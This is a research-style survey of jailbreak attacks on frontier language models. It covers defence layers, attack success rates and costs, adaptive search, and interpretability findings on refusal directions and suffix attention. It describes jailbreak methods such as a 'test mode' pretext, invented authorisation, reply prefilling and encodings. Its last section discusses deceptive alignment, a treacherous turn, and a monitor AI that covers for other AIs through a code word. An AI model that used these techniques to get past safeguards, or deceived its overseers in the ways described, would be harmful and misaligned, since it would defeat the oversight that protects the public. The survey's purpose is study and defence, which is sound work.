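A commercial model may refuse a jailbreak attempt, a safeguard classifier may block the exchange, or the company may restrict an account whose requests look suspicious over time. A published success rate may cover only one or two of these three defenses.

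Suppose a jailbreak gets past the toy model's refusals on 40% of questions about capitals, and a classifier misses 5% of the replies that name one. Testing the model alone would give an ASR of 40%, while testing the model and classifier together would give 2%. The lower figure applies only if the attacker doesn't try to evade the classifier. A prompt that makes the model answer in code might get fewer answers but hide nearly all of them from the classifier.

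OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes all three protections for GPT-6 Astra. In the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents these figures as evidence about the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol was also protected by classifiers, which may explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it despite its modest refusal rate, although the two tests used different attacks.

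OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it flags as potentially high risk, so the same prompt may work from one account and fail from another. Account monitoring matters especially for automated attacks, which may send hundreds of prohibited requests before one succeeds. The h4rm3l search, for example, led Anthropic to put extra filters on the researchers' account.

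### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers belong to the second layer. The constitution is a written description of the content to block and the content to allow. Developers use it to generate many synthetic examples, then train the classifiers on them to tell the two apart. For the toy model, the constitution might prohibit naming capitals and allow questions about French cheese, and the examples would include questions about capitals disguised in many ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that developers can respond to a new threat by revising the constitution and generating new examples. Large pools of harmless text help limit false alarms.

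Cunningham and colleagues report that the two-stage screening in the 2026 version, together with other changes, cut computation to a fortieth of what their baseline exchange classifier needed. The refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic includes any correct refusals, so the rate of mistaken refusals is at most 0.05%. Biologists and security researchers will probably encounter more mistaken refusals than other users.

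In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is strong evidence against an easy universal jailbreak but weaker evidence against partial ones, because an attack that drew full answers to only five of the eight questions would not count.

A developer can also set its classifiers to block more requests. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards cautious at launch, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the biology safeguards still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology after the company loosened them in August. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still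 more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues measured robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Some blocks present the request, for instance as a gap to fill in a fictional document. Others add a persona, encode the text or send a fixed follow-up message. Together, the blocks can form more than 100 million attacks.

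The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
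| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and is a statistical lower bound. A test of 1,000 random combinations can miss rare successes. If one combination in 500 were universal, the test would still find none about 14% of the time.

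On Grok 4.5, 77% of the experts' combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The experts succeeded mostly in the domains where random search also did best, so a low-effort random test is a reasonable way to locate a model's weak points. Of the five domains, Grok 4.5 resisted expert-guided attacks better than Grok 4.3 only in biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks fell from ten to none.

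All these attacks were static, meaning the program fixed every message before the target's first reply. The researchers left out methods that revise a prompt after each failure, such as PAIR and TAP, and gradient searches such as GCG. Their tests therefore set a minimum standard, and the researchers say that passing them doesn't make a model secure.

### Adaptive search against Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) did include methods that learn from failure. The study tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. In the table, TAP is the tree search, and PAP rewrites a request once using a persuasion technique. The fixed disguises are six simple transformations from h4rm3l, such as Base64 encoding.

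| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| TAP and PAP attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 resisted TAP better than Opus 4.8, mainly because it returned empty replies to many prompts. When it did reply, TAP succeeded about as often on both models. Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to engage, but models usually refuse in words, and some of the empty replies may have come from a filter on the service. The study did not set out to test safeguards outside the model, so its figures can't cleanly separate their effect from the model's own refusals.

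Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust, and the drop in robustness from Fable 5 was largest for persuasion. Some of that drop may be due to the attacker model, because Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1. But a stronger attacker wouldn't explain why TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most robust under every voting rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 switch places if one or two of the five judge votes are enough to count an attack as successful.

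Franco concludes that these models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That overstates the result for any particular request, since TAP failed on more than 90% of requests within its three rounds. It is more accurate when an attacker tries many requests and will accept any that work. The result is also compatible with the leaderboard's zero for Fable 5, because an attack that succeeds on 5% of requests would fall far short of the 75% that Timm and colleagues required.

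Franco also says obfuscation alone is no longer viable against frontier models. The test supports this for six simple disguises on two Anthropic models. Timm and colleagues found hundreds of static combinations of tricks, some including encodings, that worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and open weights

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. It refused every harmful request they sent directly, but three jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain tested, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

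In the first jailbreak, the attacker claims that the model is in a test mode. Someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. It took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded every time. In the second, which took about 45 minutes to develop, the attacker invents a user with special authorisation. The third took about 150 minutes and needs an interface that lets the attacker write the start of the model's reply. The second and third each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak tax was small.

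People wrote these attacks, but each is a fixed text that a script can attach to any number of requests. Automated search would have added little.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service, so any outer safeguards running there didn't stop the attacks. Someone who downloads the weights faces even fewer safeguards, because they can leave out any classifier that came with the model and no company can monitor or close their account. Only the model's refusals remain, and the user can remove those with further training. DeepSeek can fix the weakness in its next model but can't change copies of V4-Pro that people already have.

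OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B resisted most of the published attacks in Jailbreak Foundry's tests, so open-weight models don't always have weak refusals. Better safety training before release would at least stop people who can only copy a jailbreak prompt from a forum.

### Why defences need adaptive attacks

DeepSeek's model refused every direct request, but its developers could learn almost nothing from this about how it would handle a jailbreak. Testing a defence only on old jailbreaks is similarly uninformative about new ones. Suppose a filter for the toy model blocks any prompt containing the word "capital". If every question in the test set used that word, the measured ASR would be zero, but an attacker who knew about the filter would ask for the seat of government instead.

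*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. The researchers used four general methods (gradient search, reinforcement learning, random search and exploration by people), tuned each to the defence in question and gave it ample resources. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported success rates near zero.

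This is a strong reason to distrust a near-zero success rate from a fixed set of attacks. It is less informative about a commercial service that combines several defences and watches for repeated attempts, because an attacker may not get enough queries to tune an attack.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more than 99% of attempts with a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure measures resistance to a known technique, and an attacker who sees that technique fail will try another. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on Astra to check that its fixes still work, and separately runs new rounds of automated attacks.

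### Is robustness improving?

The main evidence that models' resistance is improving is that some jailbreaks now take more effort to find. UK AISI found that experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model as on another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute saw such increases only for certain models and kinds of request.

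Other evidence suggests that determined attackers still succeed. CNAS reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar attacks. UK AISI's testers needed hours to jailbreak Fable 5 in single exchanges and days to extend the attack to longer agentic tasks.

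The GPT-5.6 result is compatible with the leaderboard's finding of no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Timm and colleagues tested a later version with static attacks, while UK AISI's experts could study each failure and try again.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests with most of the leading developers, Davies reported both a 100% success rate and a large increase in difficulty. The success rate measures whether a skilled team can find a jailbreak. It would stay at 100% even if the work took a year, so it doesn't reflect defenses that slow attackers without stopping them. The amount of work required is more useful for judging who could carry out an attack, but it depends on the testers' skill and tools and can fall quickly when someone automates the work. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended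 systems.

Published jailbreak times did not clearly rise during 2026. The better-defended model in 2025 took several hours to jailbreak, about as long as GPT-5.5, which took six hours, and single exchanges with Fable 5, which also took hours. The defences may still have improved, because the tests covered different models and sometimes different subjects, and the testers had gained experience.

The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak also overstates the effort needed per request. If a search takes seven hours and the resulting jailbreak works on 1,000 requests, the search averages about 25 seconds per request. A company that hosts its own model can raise that average by detecting the jailbreak and blocking it after the first few uses.

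## Why do jailbreaks work inside the model?

A jailbreak does not change a model's weights, so it must exploit a weakness that safety training failed to remove. Researchers have looked for this weakness by comparing models' responses to different prompts, and by measuring and altering the models' activations. The prompt comparisons came first and supplied the terms that most researchers still use.

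### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt makes the model's training to refuse conflict with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs when the model can understand a kind of input that its safety training never covered, so it responds without refusing.

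Suppose a user tells the toy model to open its reply with an enthusiastic sentence and then name the capital of France. The instruction about the opening is harmless, so the model follows it. Refusals rarely follow enthusiastic openings in ordinary text, so the model's language training now favours an answer. Wei and colleagues tested such a jailbreak on GPT-4 with 32 prohibited requests, and it succeeded on seven. When they changed the required opening to "Hello!", it succeeded on two. Another jailbreak, which forbade the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded on eight requests, but on none when they reversed its rules. The jailbreaks' success therefore depended on the content of the instructions, not just their presence.

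The main example of mismatched generalization in "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" is Base64. GPT-4 had learned to read this encoding by training on internet text, but its safety training probably included few requests written that way. The attack succeeded on 34% of requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, but on only 9% when just the request was encoded. GPT-3.5 was almost immune because it usually couldn't follow the encoded request. More capable models can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that fail on less capable ones.

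Competing objectives best explains why role play, persuasion and the agreeable target phrase in gradient search work, while mismatched generalization best explains ciphers, rare languages and the scrambled letters of Best-of-N. Both help explain unreadable suffixes, which are unlike anything in the safety training and push the model towards an agreeable opening. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the strongest attacks combined the two weaknesses, and one succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. Claude v1.3 refused every request made through role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it still answered 38% of requests written in Base64.

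Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't fix either problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so the conflict between objectives is part of the training. A larger model also learns more skills that safety training has to cover.

The two explanations are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) both treat an educational pretext as a case of competing objectives, but the pretext could equally work because safety training didn't cover such requests well enough. Wei and colleagues couldn't see the weights or training data of the models they tested, and they acknowledged that their evidence was indirect.

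### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

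r = (mean for harmful instructions) − (mean for harmless instructions)

If each activation had only two numbers, and the mean activation were (5, 1) for harmful instructions and (2, 1) for harmless ones, r would be the difference, (3, 0). Only the first number would then help distinguish the average harmful instruction from the average harmless one.

Arditi and colleagues changed the activations to test whether the models use this difference in averages. When they removed the part of the activations that lay along r, the models largely stopped refusing a separate set of 100 harmful requests. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that r helps cause refusals, but they don't establish what r represents. Arditi and colleagues note that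 it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found is one of many that can switch refusal on and off. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions that pass both of these tests while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions, which are sets built by adding a few basic directions in any positive proportions. Every direction in a cone controls refusal. They also found independent directions, where removing one doesn't affect the other as the activations pass through the layers. Directions at right angles to each other can still affect each other in this way.

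Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model can't do. Yet steering a model with any of these directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing when it should and refusing too often. The paper attributes this to a core set of features that all the kinds share, with other features shaping the style of each refusal. This would also explain why a single direction worked so well in the 2024 experiments.

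Recognising harm and refusing may be separate steps. According to *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the markers that come after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, and pointed out that this disagreed with an earlier study in which such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings could both be true if harmfulness and refusal are different directions.

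The method is still in use, for example on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). All these experiments need access to a model's activations, and Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger commercial models.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, to start its replies with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful replies from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore appear almost as safe as a safety-trained one by learning little more than a few opening words.

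A calculation with the toy model shows why this is fragile. Suppose that, before safety training, the model opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and names the capital in 90% of those cases. The probability that it does both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If safety training cuts the chance of opening with "Sure" to 0.1% but changes nothing else, that probability falls to 0.0009. But if an attacker can get the model to say "Sure", it will still name the capital 90% of the time.

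To see whether real models follow this pattern, Qi and colleagues compared the Llama and Gemma chat models with their base versions. At each token of a harmful answer, they measured the KL divergence between the two versions, which indicates how much their predicted probabilities differ. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The comparison also includes changes from the rest of chat training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

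The researchers suggest that ordinary training gives a model little chance to learn to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

They tested this by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that switch partway from a harmful answer to a refusal. The table shows the success rates of three attacks before and after this training.

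| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The large drop in the first two rows is unsurprising because the new training examples closely resemble that attack. The other two attacks are better tests of the theory, and both became less effective, which supports it. But GCG kept half its success rate, so a shallow refusal is probably not the only weakness that suffixes exploit.

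*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but cites the 2024 study for this. Its own method trains a model to assess the request before replying. This spreads the effect of the training over the assessment, with a peak near the decision to answer or refuse, so an attacker has no short refusal phrase to bypass.

### How suffixes capture attention

A transformer computes its attention weights in attention heads, small units that each draw on some earlier tokens more than others. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. These heads normally drew on the harmful instruction. When the researchers appended an adversarial suffix, the heads drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. Random suffixes of the same length had much less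 effect. The researchers tested only one adversarial suffix on one small model and called the analysis preliminary.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* covers far more suffixes, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. The study took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks and blocked attention along one route at a time. Nearly every jailbreak failed when it blocked the route from the suffix to the markers just before the model's reply. Blocking other routes only sometimes had this effect.

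A suffix does more than get the model to open with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure". When the reply was started with such a phrase and the same route was blocked, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes. This additional effect may be why GCG partly survived the deeper training by Qi and colleagues.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts that made the same request. In each pair, one prompt had jailbroken the model and the other hadn't. They copied the attention layers' output at the final markers from the successful run into the failed one, and in most cases the failed prompt then worked.

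A suffix's dominance was measured by calculating what share of the attention output at the last marker came from each part of the prompt. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed very little. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layers. The pattern held even among prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful jailbreaks.

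The finding also led to a defence that weakens the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the final markers. The success rate of a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on a Qwen model and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points. The test used existing suffixes, not adaptive attacks.

The vulnerability can arise in different places even in related models. Najmuldeen and Mousavi also ran GCG against versions of their 32-layer Llama models that reply from an intermediate layer. On one set of requests, stopping at layer 15 lowered the success rate from 44% to 36% for Llama 2, but from 28% to 4% for Llama 3. The Llama 3 versions that stopped early were much less capable, which could account for some of the difference.

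### JailbreakScope

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues compared seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models, using two kinds of analysis. For the representation analysis, they trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the activations they produce, then applied the probes to jailbreak prompts. For the circuit analysis, they looked for the attention heads and other components that contribute most to words of refusal, such as "Sorry", or of agreement, such as "Sure".

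From the middle layers of Llama-2-7B onwards, the probes separated plain harmful and harmless requests with about 99% accuracy. Most jailbreak prompts looked harmless to the probes in the early layers. Prompts from ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception, which wrap the request in a task, code or a story, still looked harmless at the last layer, while those from PAIR and AutoDAN looked harmful by then. As He and colleagues point out, an accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about harmfulness, not that the model relies on it when it refuses.

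In Llama-2-7B, one attention head stood out for refusal and another for agreement. The table gives their activity, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful requests and the agreement head's normal level on harmless ones.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
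| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He et al. conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, but the table doesn't support this for every method. DeepInception and ReNeLLM have both effects. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head fully active but raise the agreement head's activity almost to its level for a harmless request. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN mostly reduce the refusal head's activity.

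The result for GCG also differs from what Arditi and colleagues found in Qwen, where a suffix greatly reduced the contribution of the main refusal heads. Both findings may be right, since the models and measurements were different, but neither can be taken as a general explanation of how suffixes work.

Across the five models, prompts scored as more harmless by the probes also shifted these components more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. That leaves roughly 40% to 60% of the variation unexplained. The two measures also aren't fully independent, because the researchers used the probes to choose the refusal and agreement words with which they identified the components.

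Some replies began with a refusal and then answered anyway. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active for the first few tokens and became less active as the model began to help. This is evidence against explaining jailbreaks by the first few tokens alone, since the jailbreak worked even though the reply opened with a refusal.

### One mechanism or many?

If all jailbreaks worked through the same internal change, a detector trained on some methods should recognise the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods. They trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Half of the attempts in each dataset had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

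On new prompts from methods in the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and often no better than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the study, which covered only Gemma 7B, Kirch, Field and Casper reported that a linear probe's accuracy fell from 93% on familiar methods to 64% on unfamiliar ones, and a non-linear probe's fell from 87% to 59%.

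Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, but their probes may have learned to recognise the methods instead. Only nine of the 35 methods succeeded more than 10% of the time on Gemma 7B, so most successes came from a few methods. A probe that labelled every many-shot prompt a success would have been right 83% of the time on that method. On an unfamiliar method with equal numbers of successes and failures, labelling prompts by method would do no better than chance. Poor transfer therefore shows that these probes didn't learn a general sign of success, but such a sign may still exist. Training probes on equal numbers of successes and failures from each method would help to settle whether it does.

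The probes detected something that affects the model's behaviour. Shifting Gemma's activations towards what the non-linear probe associated with success raised its compliance with harmful requests from 17% to 74%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 6%. Shifts based on the linear probe had much smaller effects, which suggests that a single direction doesn't capture everything involved.

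Other researchers have found more in common between methods. In two 2024 studies cited by He and colleagues, one by Sarah Ball, Frauke Kreuter and Nina Panickssery and the other by Yuping Lin and colleagues, different jailbreaks moved activations in similar ways, away from the region for harmful requests and towards the one for harmless requests. Kirch and colleagues respond that the directions found in such work gave only limited control over a model's behaviour.

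These findings are compatible if jailbreaks start differently but often end in similar ways. A cipher hides the harmful words, a story places them in a different context and a suffix draws attention away from them. Each would leave its own pattern in the activations from the prompt, which Kirch and colleagues examined. Many could still end by weakening refusal or strengthening agreement just before the reply. The two heads in Llama-2-7B suggest that even this late stage varies, so the evidence so far best fits several mechanisms with some shared parts.

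A stronger test would run prompts from many jailbreak methods while holding activation along the refusal direction, the supposed shared part, at its level for the plain request. If nearly all the jailbreaks failed, they would have a common pathway. If ciphers failed but role play still worked, there would be at least two pathways. The experiments that blocked attention from suffixes came close to this test, but they covered only GCG.

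### Do unreadable suffixes exploit bugs or features?

A suffix that means nothing to a person might work because of an accident in one model's training, or because it carries information that the model learned from its data. Which explanation is right affects whether a jailbroken model acts for an anomalous reason, meaning one that plays no part in its ordinary behaviour.

The dispute began with image classifiers, which can mistake a dog for a cat after changes too small for a person to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to images and labelled each image with the classifier's wrong answer, so a slightly altered dog was labelled a cat. They trained a new classifier on these images, and it did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that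 help to distinguish real cats from dogs, although people don't notice them.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) makes a similar argument about text. It describes a search for strings that look like nonsense but keep the meaning of a readable passage for a language model. Models could answer questions using these strings, including models not used in the search. Models fine-tuned on unreadable versions of instructions performed about as well as those fine-tuned on the originals.

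This shows that unreadable text can carry meaning for a language model, but not that jailbreak suffixes do. The search in that study selected strings that preserved a meaning, while GCG selects any string that makes the model more likely to open its reply by agreeing. Many suffixes work on requests they weren't made for, and some work on related models, as one would expect if they used features the models had learned. But they often fail on other models, which suggests that they exploit accidental quirks of particular models. Attention capture is consistent with both explanations, because a suffix could dominate the final markers through its meaning or through a quirk in how the model scores certain tokens.

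Transfer alone can't answer the question, since two models with the same design might share the same accident. An experiment based on the one by Ilyas and colleagues would be more informative, and it could use harmless behaviours. Researchers could search one model for unreadable suffixes that make it reply in French, and for others that make it reply in verse. They would then train a second model, developed separately and not yet able to follow instructions, on examples that pair each suffix with the behaviour it produced. They would train a control model on the same suffixes and replies, but with the pairings shuffled.

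Researchers would then test whether the second model had become better than the control at following *readable* requests for French or verse, which neither had seen in this training. If it had, the suffixes must have carried some of the meaning of those requests. If the two models did equally well, the suffixes probably worked because of quirks of the model on which they were found. The answer could vary from suffix to suffix. A suffix that makes a model reply in French might also work differently from one that stops it refusing, so researchers could repeat the experiment with a harmless refusal, such as the toy model's refusal to name capitals.

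## Does a jailbroken model act for anomalous reasons?

If an unreadable suffix works through a quirk of one model, the jailbroken model may be answering for a reason that plays no part in its ordinary behaviour. Alignment researchers want to detect when an AI system produces an acceptable-looking output by unusual internal means, a problem they call mechanistic anomaly detection. Some have suggested using jailbreaks as practice examples for this problem.

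### Trusted and untrusted inputs

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Its founder, Paul Christiano, explained the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), describing joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.

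A detector starts with a model and a set of trusted inputs, on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal. It must then classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous. As Erik Jenner (2024) explains in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, the detector's designers may have some untrusted inputs in advance, but they don't know which are anomalous. If they did, they could train a classifier on the labels instead.

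For the toy model that refuses to name capital cities, the trusted inputs might be 1,000 questions written by the developers, and the untrusted inputs might be messages from the public. A message is anomalous if the model handles it using a mechanism it didn't use on the developers' questions, even though the message may look ordinary. A strange-looking message, such as a question about Paris surrounded by random punctuation, isn't anomalous if the model ignores the punctuation and refuses in the usual way.

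### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's main example, a model predicts what several cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. In every trusted case, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Now suppose a thief takes the diamond between two frames of video and leaves a replica. A good model predicts the same pictures as before, but the reason they stay the same is now that the thief copied the diamond's appearance.

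The predictions alone don't distinguish the two cases, but a model that predicts the second case correctly has probably represented the theft somewhere in its activations. Jenner illustrates how a detector could use this with an imaginary model that first computes what has happened in the vault and then computes the picture. Researchers study the model only on cases without tampering and map the parts that produce its predictions. When someone tampers with a camera, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, but the mapped part that normally leads to that prediction is inactive. Some unmapped part must have produced the prediction, so the detector flags the case. Nobody has to interpret the parts for this to work, which might make it easier than explaining the model to a person.

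A real model could have many mechanisms behind one prediction, and the trusted data might include unnoticed tampering. Christiano's proposed worst-case rule uses ε, an upper limit on the share of trusted cases that bad mechanisms could explain. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new input if at least one of these sets fails to explain the model's prediction.

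Suppose a lock accounts for 70% of the trusted cases, a guard for 29.85%, an alarm for 0.05% and tampering for 0.1%, and ε is 0.2%. The lock, guard and alarm together explain 99.9%, so they form a candidate set, and the detector flags any prediction that depends on tampering. It doesn't flag one that depends on the lock, because every candidate set includes the lock. But the lock, guard and tampering explain 99.95%, so the detector also flags a prediction that depends on the alarm, and it can't distinguish the bad mechanism from the other rare one.

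A clever new defence that never occurred in the trusted cases could cause a false alarm in the same way. Christiano considers this a more severe problem, because people often want an AI system to do something new.

### Why overseers want this

An AI system can look better than it is by tampering with measurements. It can also do so through deceptive alignment, which means behaving well during training only because good behaviour serves some other goal. Christiano imagines a video predictor whose actual goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately during training because that keeps it in use, but later it could make deliberately false predictions to help a robot rebellion that would produce more paperclips.

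Researchers call the moment of change a treacherous turn. Daniel Filan (2023), who interviewed Xu about the proposal, says the hope is to detect strange events inside a network without knowing in advance what bad behaviour looks like. If the alarm came in time, overseers could shut the system down and retrain it on the case that triggered the alarm. Christiano acknowledges that this may not be enough when even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic.

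One of Jenner's examples is closer to a jailbreak. An AI system monitors other AI systems and normally reports that all is well because it has found nothing wrong. During a coup, the other systems send it a code word, and it gives the same report because of the code word. Like a jailbreak suffix, the code word is a string in the input that changes the output without changing the facts the output should depend on.

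### Forcing a model to say 170

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used GCG, the gradient search for jailbreak suffixes, to make models do many things besides answering prohibited requests. In the simplest test, they picked a sequence of random numbers and searched for a string that would make Llama-2-7B-Chat reply with those numbers. The model had practically no chance of giving that reply on its own. With an optimised string of 256 tokens in the user's message, it gave the reply every time, and a 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. Another string made a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund that its instructions prohibited.

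Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels-Koch discuss possible experiments in *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, a 2024 series of posts. In the comments, a reader proposed using forced outputs like these as a benchmark. In the reader's example, one prompt asks for 78 + 92. A second prompt asks for the same sum but includes a string, found by search, that makes the model answer 170 to any sum.

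| Question | Answer without the string | Answer with the string |
|---|---|---|
| 78 + 92 | 170 | 170 |
| 78 + 93 | 171 | 170 |
| 20 + 15 | 35 | 170 |

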